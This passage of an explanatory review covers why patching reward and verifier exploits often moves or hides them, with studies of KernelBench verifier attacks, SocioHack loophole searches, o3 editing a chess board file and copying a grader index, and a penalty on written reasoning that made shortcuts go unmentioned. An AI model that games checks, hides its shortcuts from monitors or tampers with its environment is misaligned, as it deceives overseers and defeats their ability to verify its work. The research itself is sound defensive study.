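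Zeng and colleagues' results on KernelBench show how much an attack's success can depend on access to the verifier's code. After hardening, Opus 5 made three attacks on each of 53 problems without seeing the code, and all 159 failed. If the attacks are treated as independent, this result puts the chance of success below 1.9%. When the same model could read the code, 81% of its attacks on the same verifiers succeeded, so the 1.9% bound holds only for attacks made without seeing the code.

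For one of these problems, the task was to write a faster kernel that averages the numbers in a large array. The loop repaired the verifier five times and labelled it robust after three further attacks failed. The loop's hacker was GPT-5.6 Terra, a weaker model than Opus 5. Opus 5 then found an attack that moved the real work to the computer's main processor and gave the graphics processor only tiny operations. The verifier timed only the graphics processor, so the program appeared extremely fast.

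Progress also slowed in later rounds. On Terminal Bench, the success rate of Opus 5's attacks without the code fell from 30.1% to 13.1% in the first five rounds, but only to 12.1% in the next ten. With the code, it fell from 96.1% to 72.9% and then to 63.1%. A team that watched only the attacks without the code might have concluded after five rounds that little was left to fix. Part of the slowdown may have come from loops that had already declared their verifiers robust and stopped making repairs.

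For evolution or reinforcement learning, a fair test should vary features of the search such as the algorithm, the starting bodies and the time limit. Thirty runs that share all three may miss the same exploit, while ten runs spread across different algorithms might find it. The formula gives the ten runs a looser bound, which is a reason not to rely on it alone.

### Three ways to stop

The patch-and-rerun cycle can stop because no exploits remain, because the search misses those that remain, or because the verifier no longer accepts anything useful. In all three cases, the designers see a search that returns no exploits.

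Showing that no exploits remain takes a proof or a complete check, like the one on Hodjat's multiplexer programs. Jha and Seshia distinguish two kinds of checker in their theory. One always returns a counterexample if the program is wrong, so getting none proves that the program is correct. The other can miss counterexamples, so getting none proves nothing. Nearly all the searches for exploits in robotics, evolution and code training are of the second kind. Zeng and colleagues describe their own loop's "robust" label as "an empirical stopping outcome rather than a security guarantee".

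In the mathematical methods, running out of candidates shows that the original problem has no solution. If it had one, that solution would pass every test Blankenship and Falk's algorithm adds and would still be among the candidates. Solar-Lezama's system likewise reports that the partial program can't be completed once no way to fill the holes remains.

That conclusion depends on the first requirement. Solar-Lezama's system treats a loop that runs past a set number of steps as a failure, so it can report that no solution exists when a slower one does. Zhong and colleagues' unrelaxed verifier rejected every honest program along with every attack, although the problem was solvable.

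GenProg's last run on the large programs is harder to interpret because it found no repair that passed the tests. The search was the likely problem, since the developers' own fixes passed the same tests. Without those fixes, nobody could have told whether to loosen the tests or improve the search.

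## Why do some patches only move or hide the exploit?

The convergence proofs assume that the set of candidates stays the same from round to round. In practice it often grows because designers add computing power or switch to a stronger model. A patch that worked on the old candidates may not work on the new ones. According to an argument from AI alignment research known as the nearest unblocked strategy, the next exploit will often look a lot like the last one.

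### From one drug to the next

*Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on Arbital, a website that explained ideas in AI alignment, imagines an AI whose score is human happiness. At first the AI is fairly weak and raises the score in ways its programmers like, such as telling jokes and taking out people's rubbish. When the programmers give it more computing power, it can also consider giving people heroin, which scores higher than jokes. They notice in time and deduct 100 points whenever the AI gives humans heroin.

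The AI next plans to give people cocaine. When the programmers penalise every prohibited drug, it plans to research a new drug that isn't on the list. When they penalise giving people any psychoactive drug by force, it plans to build a separate machine to do it. It then plans to pay humans to do it, and after that to advertise heroin so that people take it voluntarily. Once the programmers have penalised those plans too, the AI goes back to taking out the rubbish. All seems well until it becomes capable enough to alter people's brains directly, and by then the programmers can no longer edit its score.

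In each round the programmers subtract a deduction $D_i$ from the score $U_i$:

$$U_{i+1}(x) = U_i(x) - D_i(x) .$$

Wherever $D_i$ is zero, the new score equals the old one. Plans that resemble the banned one but avoid the deduction therefore still score highly for the same reasons it did, and the highest-scoring plan left is often the one most like it.

The argument has three premises. First, the search selects candidates by their results, so when designers block one, a similar candidate with the same result can take its place. Second, the possible candidates are too varied for anyone to describe all those similar to the blocked one. Third, the designers have no exact definition of what they want.

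Arbital claims that under these conditions patching cannot solve some problems. The set of poisonous molecules has an extremely complicated boundary even though a single word describes it, and on this view so does the set of outcomes that people would call good. A handful of penalties or a collection of labelled examples covers only part of that boundary, so the exploit comes back whenever the search expands to more candidates. The article suggests instead letting an AI choose only among kinds of plan that people have approved. That rule would have excluded the elbow walk of Cully's six-legged robot, because nobody had thought of it.

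### When does a ban hold?

The argument fails when one of its premises is false. In noughts and crosses, for example, anyone can check the whole board and confirm that no other square works almost like the centre, so banning the centre leaves no close substitute.

The rules of chess define checkmate exactly, so the designers of a chess program never have to patch the definition of winning. They may still have trouble patching how the program plays. Arbital gives the example of a poor early program that keeps throwing its queen away on the right edge of the board. If the designers forbid that, it may start throwing the queen away on the left edge.

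An exact definition also helps only if the search can't interfere with the check. Palisade Research, a group that studies AI risks, told language models to win a game against Stockfish, a chess engine they could not beat. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 hacked the game's environment in 88% of its runs and never won a normal game. It edited the file that stored the board, so the definition of checkmate, though correct, was applied to a position the model had changed.

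A ban can also hold because the candidates just outside it are no longer the best ones available. Suppose an exploit scores 100, similar candidates lose 4 points for each step away from it, and the best legitimate solution scores 80. A ban that reaches 3 steps leaves neighbours that score almost 88, so the search returns another exploit. A ban that reaches 6 steps leaves nothing nearby above 76, and the search returns the legitimate solution. If the exploit scores $s$, the score falls by $k$ per step and the best legitimate solution scores $g$, the ban has to reach further than

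$$\frac{s-g}{k} ,$$

which is 5 steps here. Bans therefore work best against exploits that stop paying as soon as anything about them changes, and on problems where honest work scores nearly as well as cheating.

A more capable search doesn't necessarily make things worse, because it finds new legitimate solutions as well as new exploits. If it raised the best legitimate score in the example from 80 to 90, the ban that reached only 3 steps would be enough.

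Patching an exploit doesn't always lead to a similar one. Krcah's somersaulting poles were similar to the towers they replaced, but GenProg's programs that slept forever had little in common with the one that deleted the answer files, and the sixth test for nullhttpd led to a good repair.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied beneath the article that the basic concern was sensible but that reasonable people would mostly not build systems this way. Christiano wrote that maximising a score while excluding bad solutions with ad hoc penalties "looks totally doomed". That may be right for an AI with a goal as broad as human happiness, but the teams behind Kevin and the walking robots built narrower systems in roughly this way and got useful results.

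### Loopholes in 72 sets of rules

People subject to laws behave much as the argument predicts. Arbital notes that after a government outlaws a profitable scheme, the next one very often barely evades the letter of the law. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model would do the same under reinforcement learning.

Their benchmark, SocioHack, contains 72 simulated rule systems. For 32 of them the team started from real regulations with known loopholes, took out the amendments that had closed those loopholes, and kept the amendments as an answer key. Another 20 are invented systems with planted loopholes, and the last 20 retell the invented ones in fictional worlds. Each training round works like this:

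1. The model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, reads the rules, the scoring scheme and every patch so far, and writes a batch of plans in ordinary language.
2. A second model, Gemini 3 Flash, translates each plan into actions from a fixed list, works out the consequences and scores them.
3. A plan that breaks a patch earns zero. Other plans earn more the higher they rank within the batch, with a bonus for beating the best score so far.
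4. The system turns each successful loophole into a written patch and adds it to the rules for the next round.

The model has no instructions to look for loopholes, but on the 32 historical systems its plans still matched 61% of the amendments in the answer key. Training explains only part of this result, because the untrained model matched 54% with the same number of plans and no patches. On the fictional systems, the untrained model did better, with 61% against the trained model's 52%. The historical loopholes were already public, and the model may have read about some of them.

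The runs that bear most directly on patching are five in which Liu and colleagues extended training from 10 rounds to 100.

| Rule system | Different loopholes found | Patches at the end | Round with the best score | Plans that passed in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government procurement | 46 | 42 | 50 | 0% |
| Airline tickets | 65 | 54 | 0 | 17% |
| Basketball salary cap | 12 | 12 | 36 | 0% |
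| Drug patents | 64 | 58 | 12 | 0% |
| Credit cards | 32 | 32 | 1 | 0% |

Liu and colleagues found that many patches addressed the visible wording of the reward but left the mechanism alone. In the drug patent and credit card systems, later plans adapted to the language of the patches and kept the same underlying exploit. Loopholes kept accumulating through all 100 rounds. Scores levelled off early on average, though two of the five runs reached their highest scores fairly late.

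The real history of American drug patents follows a similar course. In 2003 Congress limited brand-name companies to a single 30-month hold on each generic competitor's application. In 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that settlements that delay generic drugs can be challenged under antitrust law. Bills against other delaying tactics were still before Congress in 2026. Each reform closes one way of delaying a competitor, but delay is still worth a lot of money.

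The growing count of loopholes understates how well the patches worked. The airline run never beat the best score from its first batch, and many of the later plans in these runs scored poorly. The patches may have removed most of the profit even as the number of loopholes rose, since a trivial loophole adds as much to the count as a lucrative one. The reward system also kept the search going because it ranked plans only against others in the same batch, so the best plan in a poor batch could earn nearly as much reward as the best in a rich one. A company, by contrast, would probably drop a plan that was no longer profitable.

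The zeros in the last column could mean that the patches were finally blocking the exploits, or that there were so many patches that almost no plan could satisfy them all. Liu and colleagues don't report testing honest plans against the accumulated patches. Zhong's team ran that kind of test on their verifier for GPU kernels and discovered that it was rejecting everything.

The team also tested whether heavier penalties would help. Each scoring scheme already deducted points for bad outcomes, such as 100 points for a suspended account. They multiplied these deductions by a factor $\lambda$ between 0 and 20 and left the gains unchanged:

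$$\text{score} = \text{gains} - \lambda \times \text{deductions} .$$

A larger $\lambda$ delayed the first successful loophole but barely changed the share of historical loopholes that the model found. Even at $\lambda = 20$, it found most of them. This may be because $\lambda$ in the formula only affects the scores of plans that trigger a deduction, and many loopholes exist because the rules don't penalize them.

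A language model served as both simulator and judge, so some of these results may reflect its mistakes. The judge's decisions about whether a plan matched an amendment agreed with human labels in 93 of 100 cases, and people accepted about 90% of the simulator's readings of which actions a plan contained. These checks support the matching figures better than they support the loophole counts in the long runs, where many plans had no amendment to match.

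A machine also wrote the patches. A regulator who understood how a scheme worked might have closed ten variants with one rule. The long runs are therefore decent evidence that a search can continue for a hundred rounds against narrow patches, but they don't show much about how long it would last against well-written ones.

### A penalty on what the model writes

The plans in SocioHack had to get past patches that anyone could read. A patch can also lead a search to drop the evidence designers use to find exploits, as happened to Google by accident.

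Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the reasoning often mentions a shortcut the model is about to take. OpenAI's paper *CoT Monitoring* showed that a weaker model, GPT-4o, could detect o3-mini's exploits by reading this reasoning, and that this can work far better than watching only actions and outputs. A designer might therefore want to deduct reward whenever the reasoning mentions taking a shortcut.

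Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. Terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning. But features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common in the solutions, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden from the training signal, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

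The rise in the share of shortcuts that are silent would not by itself show that the patch had failed. Suppose a model starts with 100 shortcuts, 11 silent and 89 open, and the penalty eliminates 70 of the open ones but none of the silent ones. The silent share would rise from 11% to about 37% (11 of 30), but the patch would have succeeded because the model would be taking far fewer shortcuts overall.

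The 26% rise rules this out if those features are a good guide to shortcuts. If so, the 100 shortcuts became 126, of which about 46 were silent and 80 open. Silent shortcuts roughly quadrupled, while open ones fell by only about a tenth. The terms fell much more, by 61%, so perhaps the model also began mentioning its shortcuts more briefly or in different words. The penalty may not have caused the rise in shortcuts, since they can become more common in training anyway, but it didn't prevent it.

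This can happen without the model intending to deceive anyone. If two exploits earn the same reward but only one shows a sign that is penalized, training makes the other more common. A patch that acts on a sign of the exploit therefore selects for exploits without that sign. Similarly, Ofria's first test did not remove programs that copied faster only when they were not being tested.

The designers also lose a way of finding exploits. Somebody reading the reasoning in Google's run would have missed about one shortcut in nine before the penalty took effect, and more than one in three by the end. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, cite the accident as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

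Other models might react more or less strongly. Cheng (2026), who drew attention to the figures, says in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Gemini models are generally better than OpenAI's at controlling what they write in their reasoning. Anthropic has made a similar mistake to Google's. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic's accident affected about 8% of the training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview and was at least the company's second such incident. It argues that the accident makes the model's reasoning a less reliable guide to its intentions.

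There is some evidence that patches can do more than move or hide the exploit. *CoT Monitoring* reports that adding a monitor of the agents' reasoning to the reward made them more capable and better behaved when optimisation was light. Longer or stronger training gives the agents more chances to find exploits that the monitor misses. *Countdown-Code* (2026) found that real performance recovered when detected exploits were penalised, but its penalties could draw on information about whether the model had actually cheated, which is much better evidence than a clue in its writing.

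### Symptom or cause?

A patch treats a symptom if it acts on a feature the known exploits share, and a cause if it removes the reason they scored well. Sims's falling creatures scored well because they got credit for falling. Their height was a symptom, and the settling period dealt with the cause. Treating a symptom can be enough if the exploit can't work without it, as with the centre square in noughts and crosses. But Google's model could take a shortcut just as easily without mentioning it, so a patch that acted on the mention would not necessarily stop the shortcut.

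A designer can often tell whether a patch removed an exploit or only moved or hid it by scoring the old exploit again. With the settling period in place, a toppling creature earns nothing for its fall. Under a height limit, the designer first needs to shorten the creature to just under the limit, then check whether falling still earns a reward. To test a patch on a program, the designer can rewrite the forbidden line differently, keep everything else, and run the verifier. If the edited exploit still beats the best legitimate solution, the patch only moved or hid the exploit.

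When there is no obvious way to edit the exploit by hand, the designer can have the search do it by starting a new run from the old exploit, with the patch in place, instead of from a random candidate. If a close variant still scores well, this run is much more likely to find it than an ordinary rerun, and usually with much less computation. Failing to find a variant is weaker evidence than finding one, for the same reasons that a few clean runs are weak evidence.

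Patches can also be tested on exploits they were not written for. Liu and colleagues put loopholes from two search methods under a shared, growing set of patches for five rounds. When the team considered them separately, the two kinds needed about the same number of patches per loophole on average. But once the patches were shared, many of the loopholes from an evolutionary method quickly stopped working, although they had looked independent, while those from reinforcement learning kept working much longer. A patch that closes several exploits it was not written for has probably reached something they share. It may also be so broad that it rejects legitimate solutions, so the designer should test it on some of those too.

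These checks need a measure that neither the score nor the patch has affected. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) shows training runs on two reasoning tasks in which accuracy on the training questions rose sharply while accuracy on separate test questions stalled or fluctuated. Such a gap can reveal an exploit even when the model's written reasoning looks sensible. In Google's run, the features of the solutions revealed the exploit. If the designers add this measure to the reward, the search will start to select for exploits that don't show up on it, so the designers need to keep at least one good measure out of training.

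Researchers are also trying to measure causes more directly. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026) introduces a mathematical framework for working out which training pressures make a trait more common. A team could use such measurements to choose what to repair before writing a patch, instead of testing afterwards whether the patch addressed the cause.

How far back to trace a cause is partly a matter of judgement. The 2003 limit on holds against generic drugs removed the cause of one loophole, but to someone who wants cheap medicines sooner, it treated only a symptom, because delay remained profitable. Almost every exploit can be traced back to a score that stands in for the real goal, but a repair doesn't have to go back that far, as long as no variant of the exploit scores better than the best honest solution.

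## Can an exploit be closed without forbidding any kind of solution?

Sims's settling period and simulator repairs stopped exploits without restricting how creatures could look or move. Designers have also done this by removing something the exploit needs, varying what it relies on, rewarding progress so that going round in circles earns nothing, or keeping many different candidates and discarding the exploits at the end.

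### Removing what the exploit needs

An agent can't copy an answer file that isn't there. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, measured how well this approach works. Thirteen language models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek worked as agents, running commands and writing files in a sealed environment. Their tasks included cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs. A record of every command and file access showed which runs had used an exploit.

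In one task, the agent had to find certain request IDs in a 50-megabyte log. An honest solution took about eight commands. OpenAI's o3 listed the nearby files, found an index meant for the grader that already contained the IDs, and copied them in two commands. Its answer was correct, so no test of the answer could have exposed the exploit. A ban on suspiciously short solutions might have caught it, but would also have rejected an agent that did the whole search in one well-written command. When Thaman removed the index from the agent's environment, the model solved the task honestly.

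Thaman tried four measures, first separately and then together:

- Reduced file access: the agent sees only the inputs for its current step.
- Protected grading: the grader runs outside the agent's environment, its files are off limits, and badly formatted output fails.
- Step checks: the grader recomputes intermediate results or looks for evidence that the agent really did each step.
- Randomised outputs: file names change from one run to the next, or a random marker has to carry through the intermediate files.

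The starting point was an ordinary setup, with grading scripts and spare files within the agent's reach, as in SWE-bench.

| Measures in place | Runs with an exploit | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5% | |
| Randomised outputs | 5.2% | 20% |
| Step checks | 4.4% | 32% |
| Reduced file access | 4.1% | 37% |
| Protected grading | 3.8% | 42% |
| All four | 0.8% | 88% |

The four separate reductions add up to 8.5 percentage points, more than the initial exploit rate of 6.5%, so the measures must overlap, though not by much. If each had blocked its share of exploits independently of the others, 1.3% of runs would still have contained one, which is higher than the actual figure.

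Task success was 83.2% without the hardening measures and 82.8% with all four, a difference easily explained by chance. Thaman counts a correct answer as a success even if the agent copied it, so the share of runs that succeeded honestly was somewhere between 76.7% and 83.2% before hardening, and between 82.0% and 82.8% after it. Hardening reduced honest successes by at most about one per hundred runs, and may well have increased them.

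Some of these measures do restrict the agent, though. One version of the step checks requires the agent to produce its intermediate files with a particular pattern of commands, so it would reject a correct file made another way. Strict formatting rules can reject a correct answer because a field is missing. The grader and its files can be moved out of the agent's reach without rejecting correct work, and those changes probably account for much of the improvement.

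Hiding the tests can still hurt an honest agent if some requirement, such as the exact layout of the output, appeared only in the tests. The instructions must then state that requirement. Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026) do this in *Tev*, with a collection of 1,170 training tasks for agents. Each task has a public description of the required files and formats, while the grading code stays hidden. They admit a task only if 14 deliberate attempts to game it all score zero.

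If the only protection is hiding the grader, anyone who finds a way to see it can still use the exploit, as Zeng's team found on KernelBench.

Models also use the remaining exploits more often when tasks are harder. Thaman gave the same 13 models longer versions of the tasks, which took a median of 23 commands to solve honestly, up from 12, and left the same exploits available. The exploit rate rose for every model, from 13.9% to 22.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero and from zero to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These models are now several generations old, and Thaman expects hardening to help less as models get better at finding subtler exploits.

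### Making the exploit unreliable

In Kai Olav Ellefsen's experiment with food and poison, which Lehman and colleagues describe, a network that ate every second item was right only about half the time once the experimenters shuffled the order. They didn't forbid alternating, but it no longer worked well. The order has to change from test to test for this to work, because evolution can fit a network to any single fixed order.

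Designers can do the same with anything a legitimate solution shouldn't depend on. How much they need to vary it depends on how well the exploit scores. Suppose an exploit scores $s$ in a share $q$ of the tests and nothing in the rest, while the best legitimate solution scores $g$ in all of them. The exploit loses on average only if

$$q < \frac{g}{s} .$$

When scores are averaged, an exploit that scores 25% more than honest work has to fail in more than a fifth of the tests to rank below honest work, and one that scores ten times as much has to fail in more than nine out of ten. If you take each candidate's worst score instead, as Thompson and Layzell did with their four chips, a single failure is enough.

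Robotics researchers have long used this method. In 1995 Nick Jakobi, Phil Husbands and Inman Harvey, at the University of Sussex, evolved controllers for a simulated Khepera, a small two-wheeled robot, with different amounts of random noise in its sensors and motors, then ran the controllers on the real robot. Behaviour matched the simulation best when the simulated noise was about as large as the real noise. A controller evolved without noise can rely on exact sensor readings that a real robot never reproduces, and one evolved with too much noise can rely on the noise itself.

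Jakobi later proposed carefully simulating only the few features of the world that a behaviour needs. Everything else in the simulation could be crude, as long as it varied so much from trial to trial that no controller could depend on it. This approach is attractive for patching exploits because a bug that behaves differently in every trial is hard to exploit, so nobody has to find the simulator's bugs one at a time.

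Robotics researchers now call this approach domain randomisation. In 2017 Josh Tobin and colleagues used it to train a neural network to locate objects from simulated pictures with random colours, textures, lighting and camera positions. The pictures did not look realistic, but the network could locate real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres. For walking robots, designers typically vary properties such as friction, body weight and motor strength.

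Too much variation makes a robot overcautious. Suppose a robot falls if its speed in metres per second is more than twice the friction coefficient of the floor, and a fall scores zero. On the real floor, friction is 0.8, so the robot could walk at 1.6 m/s. But its designers train it on floors with friction anywhere from 0.2 to 1.0, all equally likely. At a fixed speed $v$ of at least 0.4, its average score is

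$$v \times \frac{1 - v/2}{0.8} ,$$

which is highest at $v = 1$. The robot ends up more than a third slower than it could be. If the designers score it on its worst floor, it slows to 0.4 m/s. Training on floors between 0.7 and 0.9 would give 1.4 m/s, but then the designers need to know the real floor fairly well. A robot that can feel its feet slipping can avoid much of this loss by adjusting its speed to the floor.

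Randomisation can also rule out solutions that depend on something real. If food and poison really alternated in the environment where Ellefsen's networks had to operate, alternating would be an excellent strategy. Shuffling the order in which the logic engine evaluates rules would have broken Hodjat's compact multiplexer programs, even though that order never changes in use. As with Thompson's circuit, each extra condition can only shrink the set of legitimate solutions. Randomisation avoids excluding solutions the designers want only if they vary each condition no more widely than it will vary in use.

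The evidence is thinner for language-model agents. Randomised outputs had the smallest effect of Thaman's four measures, probably because an agent that can list the files in a folder can find an answer file under any name. Hu and colleagues use the idea to check the verifier. Their hidden tests include rewritten outputs that keep the original meaning and so must get the same grade, and plausible but wrong outputs that must fail. A verifier that relies on incidental formatting should fail one of these tests before any agent is given the task.

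### Rewarding progress without creating a loop

Some exploits come from reward shaping, in which designers add smaller rewards to guide a system towards its goal. Popov's team, for example, rewarded a robot arm for steps towards stacking two bricks.

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm trained a simulated bicycle to balance and then ride to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't punish it for riding away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. Each lap of a circle with a 30-metre radius takes the bicycle 60 metres towards a distant goal and 60 metres back, and only the movement towards the goal counted in its reward.

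A ban on riding in circles would have stopped this, but a bicycle that starts out facing the wrong way has to turn round. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found a repair that leaves every route open. The designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which might measure how close the state is to the goal. The added reward for moving from $s$ to the next state $s'$ is

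$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) ,$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Moving to a state with a higher potential generally earns a reward, and moving back takes it away again.

Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on the paper, gives an example without discounting. A bicycle moves along a row of four positions. Each move loses 1 point, and the final move from the fourth position into the goal earns 100. If the designer adds 3 points for every move in the right direction along the row, going one step back and one step forward earns $-1 + 2 = 1$ point. The direct route earns 106 points and each such detour adds another, so the bicycle earns more if it takes longer to reach the goal. If the designer instead gives the four positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, a step forward still gains 3 extra points, but a step back loses 3 extra points. The detour then loses 2 points overall, as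 it did before the designer added any hints.

This works for any potential and any route, because the terms cancel in pairs. Over a route $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$, the added rewards sum to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\bigl(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\bigr) = \bigl(\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\bigr)+\bigl(\gamma^2\Phi(s_2)-\gamma\Phi(s_1)\bigr)+\dots = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0) .$$

Only the first and last states remain in the sum. Without discounting ($\gamma = 1$), the sum is zero for a route that ends where it began ($s_T = s_0$).

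*ViStep-RL* (2026) proves the converse for rewards that depend on a progress score before and after each step. If such a reward adds up to zero around every loop, it must be a difference of potentials. To see why, let $h(x)$ be the reward for going from 0 to $x$. The loop from 0 to $x$ and back must total zero, so going from $x$ to 0 earns $-h(x)$. The loop from 0 to $x$ to $y$ and back to 0 must also total zero, so going from $x$ to $y$ earns $h(y) - h(x)$. Rewarding an agent for its current progress at every step fails this test, because an agent that stops halfway keeps receiving reward.

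With discounting, the shaping rewards around a loop don't always sum to zero. Take $\gamma = 0.9$ and a state with a potential of $-10$. Leaving the state and returning two steps later earns $(0.81 - 1)\times(-10) = 1.9$ points, which looks like the bicycle's exploit. But if every route ends at a potential of zero, the discounted shaping reward from this state onwards always totals 10. An agent that loops first gets 1.9 from the loop and only 8.1 from the rest of its route, because the two-step delay discounts the later rewards. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) states that individual steps around a cycle may earn positive rewards, but looping never raises the total.

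The theorem guarantees that the best policies with the added reward are exactly the best policies without it. If $Q^*(s,a)$ is the most reward an agent can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$, shaping changes it to

$$Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s) .$$

The deduction is the same for every action in that state, so the best action doesn't change. Klassen notes that nearly optimal policies also stay nearly optimal. Ng and colleagues proved that no other kind of added reward for moving between states is safe in every task. A designer who knows more about a particular task may find other kinds that are safe for that task.

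In tasks that end, the guarantee holds only if every final state has a potential of zero. Otherwise an agent that can stop early may do better by stopping at a state with a high potential and keeping the credit. The potential can be badly wrong without breaking the guarantee. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) gets potentials from a model that interprets images, and points out that the ordering of policies stays the same even if the potentials are incorrect. If the potential changes during training, each reward has to use the old state's potential from when the agent left it and the new state's potential from when the agent arrived. Bahrpeyma warns that training systems lose the guarantee if they store old experience and recompute only half of each reward.

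A wrong potential can still slow learning a lot. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that learning speed depends on how the designer defines the potential. For the simplest learning algorithms, adding a potential is equivalent to giving the learner $\Phi(s)$ as its initial estimate of how good each state is. The quality of that estimate affects how quickly the learner improves, but not which policy is best.

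This also means that potential-based shaping can't repair a wrong score. If Sims had added a potential to his original speed score, the falling towers would still have been the best creatures. The theorem guarantees that the potential doesn't change which behavior scores best, even when that behavior is an exploit. Potential-based shaping prevents only the exploits that the hints would otherwise create.

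Rewards meant to guide language models through intermediate steps have created quite a few exploits. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes training a model partly on the share of steps in its mathematical solutions that a grading model judged correct. The trained model learned to pad its solutions with trivial steps. A problem it had solved in 19 steps later took 39, with simple additions spread over several lines. *Stop Summation* (2025) found that adding up the rewards for individual steps could lead a model to write more and more thinking steps and fewer that solved the problem. It proposes using the minimum of the step rewards instead, which extra easy steps can't raise. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that when language models write rewards for other learners, a bonus repeated at every step can favour an agent that delays finishing.

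*On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) gives a model the difference between one step's reward and the next one's, so that the rewards for later steps cancel. The total from any step onwards is then that step's own reward plus the reward for a correct final answer, however many steps follow, so padding doesn't increase it.

Hu and colleagues keep the cancelling sum but deliberately give up the guarantee. Their potential $\Phi$ measures how much of a task an agent's files show to be complete, from 0 to 1. The training algorithm compares eight attempts at the same task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If all eight fail and score zero, the attempts provide no training signal. This happens 66% of the time for an agent that passes 5% of the time. Potential-based shaping wouldn't help, because every attempt starts from the same state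 and would have to end at a potential of zero, so the shaping would give all eight the same total.

They therefore let the agent keep its final potential:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + 0.25\,\Phi(s_T) & \text{if the attempt passes,} \\ 0.25\,\Phi(s_T) & \text{if it fails.} \end{cases}$$

Destroying finished work and redoing it still earns no extra reward. Two attempts that produce the same files by different methods get the same reward, so an unusual method isn't penalized. A passing attempt always has $\Phi = 1$ and earns 1.25, while a failing one earns at most 0.25.

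But the agent's best policy can now change. Suppose one approach passes 30% of the time and otherwise achieves nothing, for an average reward of 0.375. Another passes only 20% of the time but is 90% complete when it fails, for an average of 0.43. Training would favour the second approach even though it solves fewer tasks. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that such reversals can happen and work out bounds on them. In return, they get a useful signal from tasks that the agent can't yet finish. On one set of computing and mathematics tasks, their 27-billion-parameter model solved 28% of the tasks at least once in five attempts, 65% more than the model they started from, though the new training tasks also contributed to this gain.

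### Keeping many solutions and choosing afterwards

A search that returns only its best scorer will return an exploit whenever one scores highest. MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015, returns a whole collection. Before the run, the designer chooses a few features that describe how candidates differ and divides their possible values into a grid of categories. The algorithm then works like this:

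1. Generate some random candidates.
2. Test each one to get its score and its features, which determine its category.
3. Store it if its category is empty or if it beats the candidate already there. Otherwise discard it.
4. Pick a stored candidate at random, make a slightly altered copy, and go back to step 2 with the copy.

The run ends when the computing budget runs out. Candidates compete only within their own category, so a slow gait that uses four legs doesn't have to beat a fast one that uses six. Cully's team, whose six-legged robot learned to walk upside down, sorted gaits by how much time each foot spent on the ground. Five levels for each of the six feet made $5^6 = 15{,}625$ categories. When the robot broke a leg, it tried gaits from the collection until it found one that still worked.

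The same collection lets a designer remove exploits one at a time. If the upside-down gait had depended on a simulator bug, the team could have deleted that entry without adding a rule about feet or body position. They could have kept everything else, including any other gait that barely used the feet.

Keeping only the best candidate in each category protects good solutions only if the exploit falls in a different category. If Sims's creatures were sorted by height alone, the tallest category would contain a falling tower, because it outscores any tall creature that walks. Deleting the tower would leave the category empty, and if the designer resumed the search, it would probably find another tower. A second feature, such as how many separate steps a creature takes, would put towers and walkers in different categories without forbidding either. Keeping several candidates in each category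 might also save the walker, unless towers take all the places. Either way, the designer needs at least a rough idea of how the exploit differs from a good solution. A rough idea is enough because a badly chosen feature doesn't reject anything by itself.

Exploits can also take over much of the collection. The algorithm breeds from whatever it has stored, so a simulator bug that works for one body may soon fill the neighbouring categories with variants. People then have to look at the results. Watching 13,000 gaits for a minute each would take more than 200 hours. A designer who needs only one good solution can stop much sooner. If a share $q$ of the stored candidates are exploits and the designer inspects them in random order, it takes about

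$$\frac{1}{1-q}$$

inspections on average to find one that isn't, or ten if 90% are exploits. Starting with the highest scorers will often take longer, since that is where exploits tend to be.

A search that keeps a variety of solutions can still exploit a weak verifier. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a 2025 system in which language models repeatedly rewrite programs, stores the programs in a database partly inspired by MAP-Elites. Terence Tao, who used it with colleagues on a range of mathematical problems, reported that it was extremely good at finding exploits in their checking code. In one problem, the points of a figure had to be equal distances apart, and the verifier allowed for small rounding errors. AlphaEvolve put many of the points in almost the same place, so the differences between the distances fell within that allowance. Tao's remedy for this kind of exploit was to use exact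 arithmetic or strict bounds on the error, which still accept every figure that solves the problem.

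## Can penalties, learned intentions or weaker optimisation replace a ban?

Tao could repair his checking code because he could exactly define the figure he wanted. Designers often have no such definition and can't remove whatever the exploit relies on. They can still make exploits less rewarding, have the system work out what they meant, keep it close to behaviour they trust, or change what it learns from an exploit. None of these methods forbids a kind of solution, but they can all make the system miss good ones.

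### Fixed and adjustable penalties

The simplest penalty has a fixed weight:

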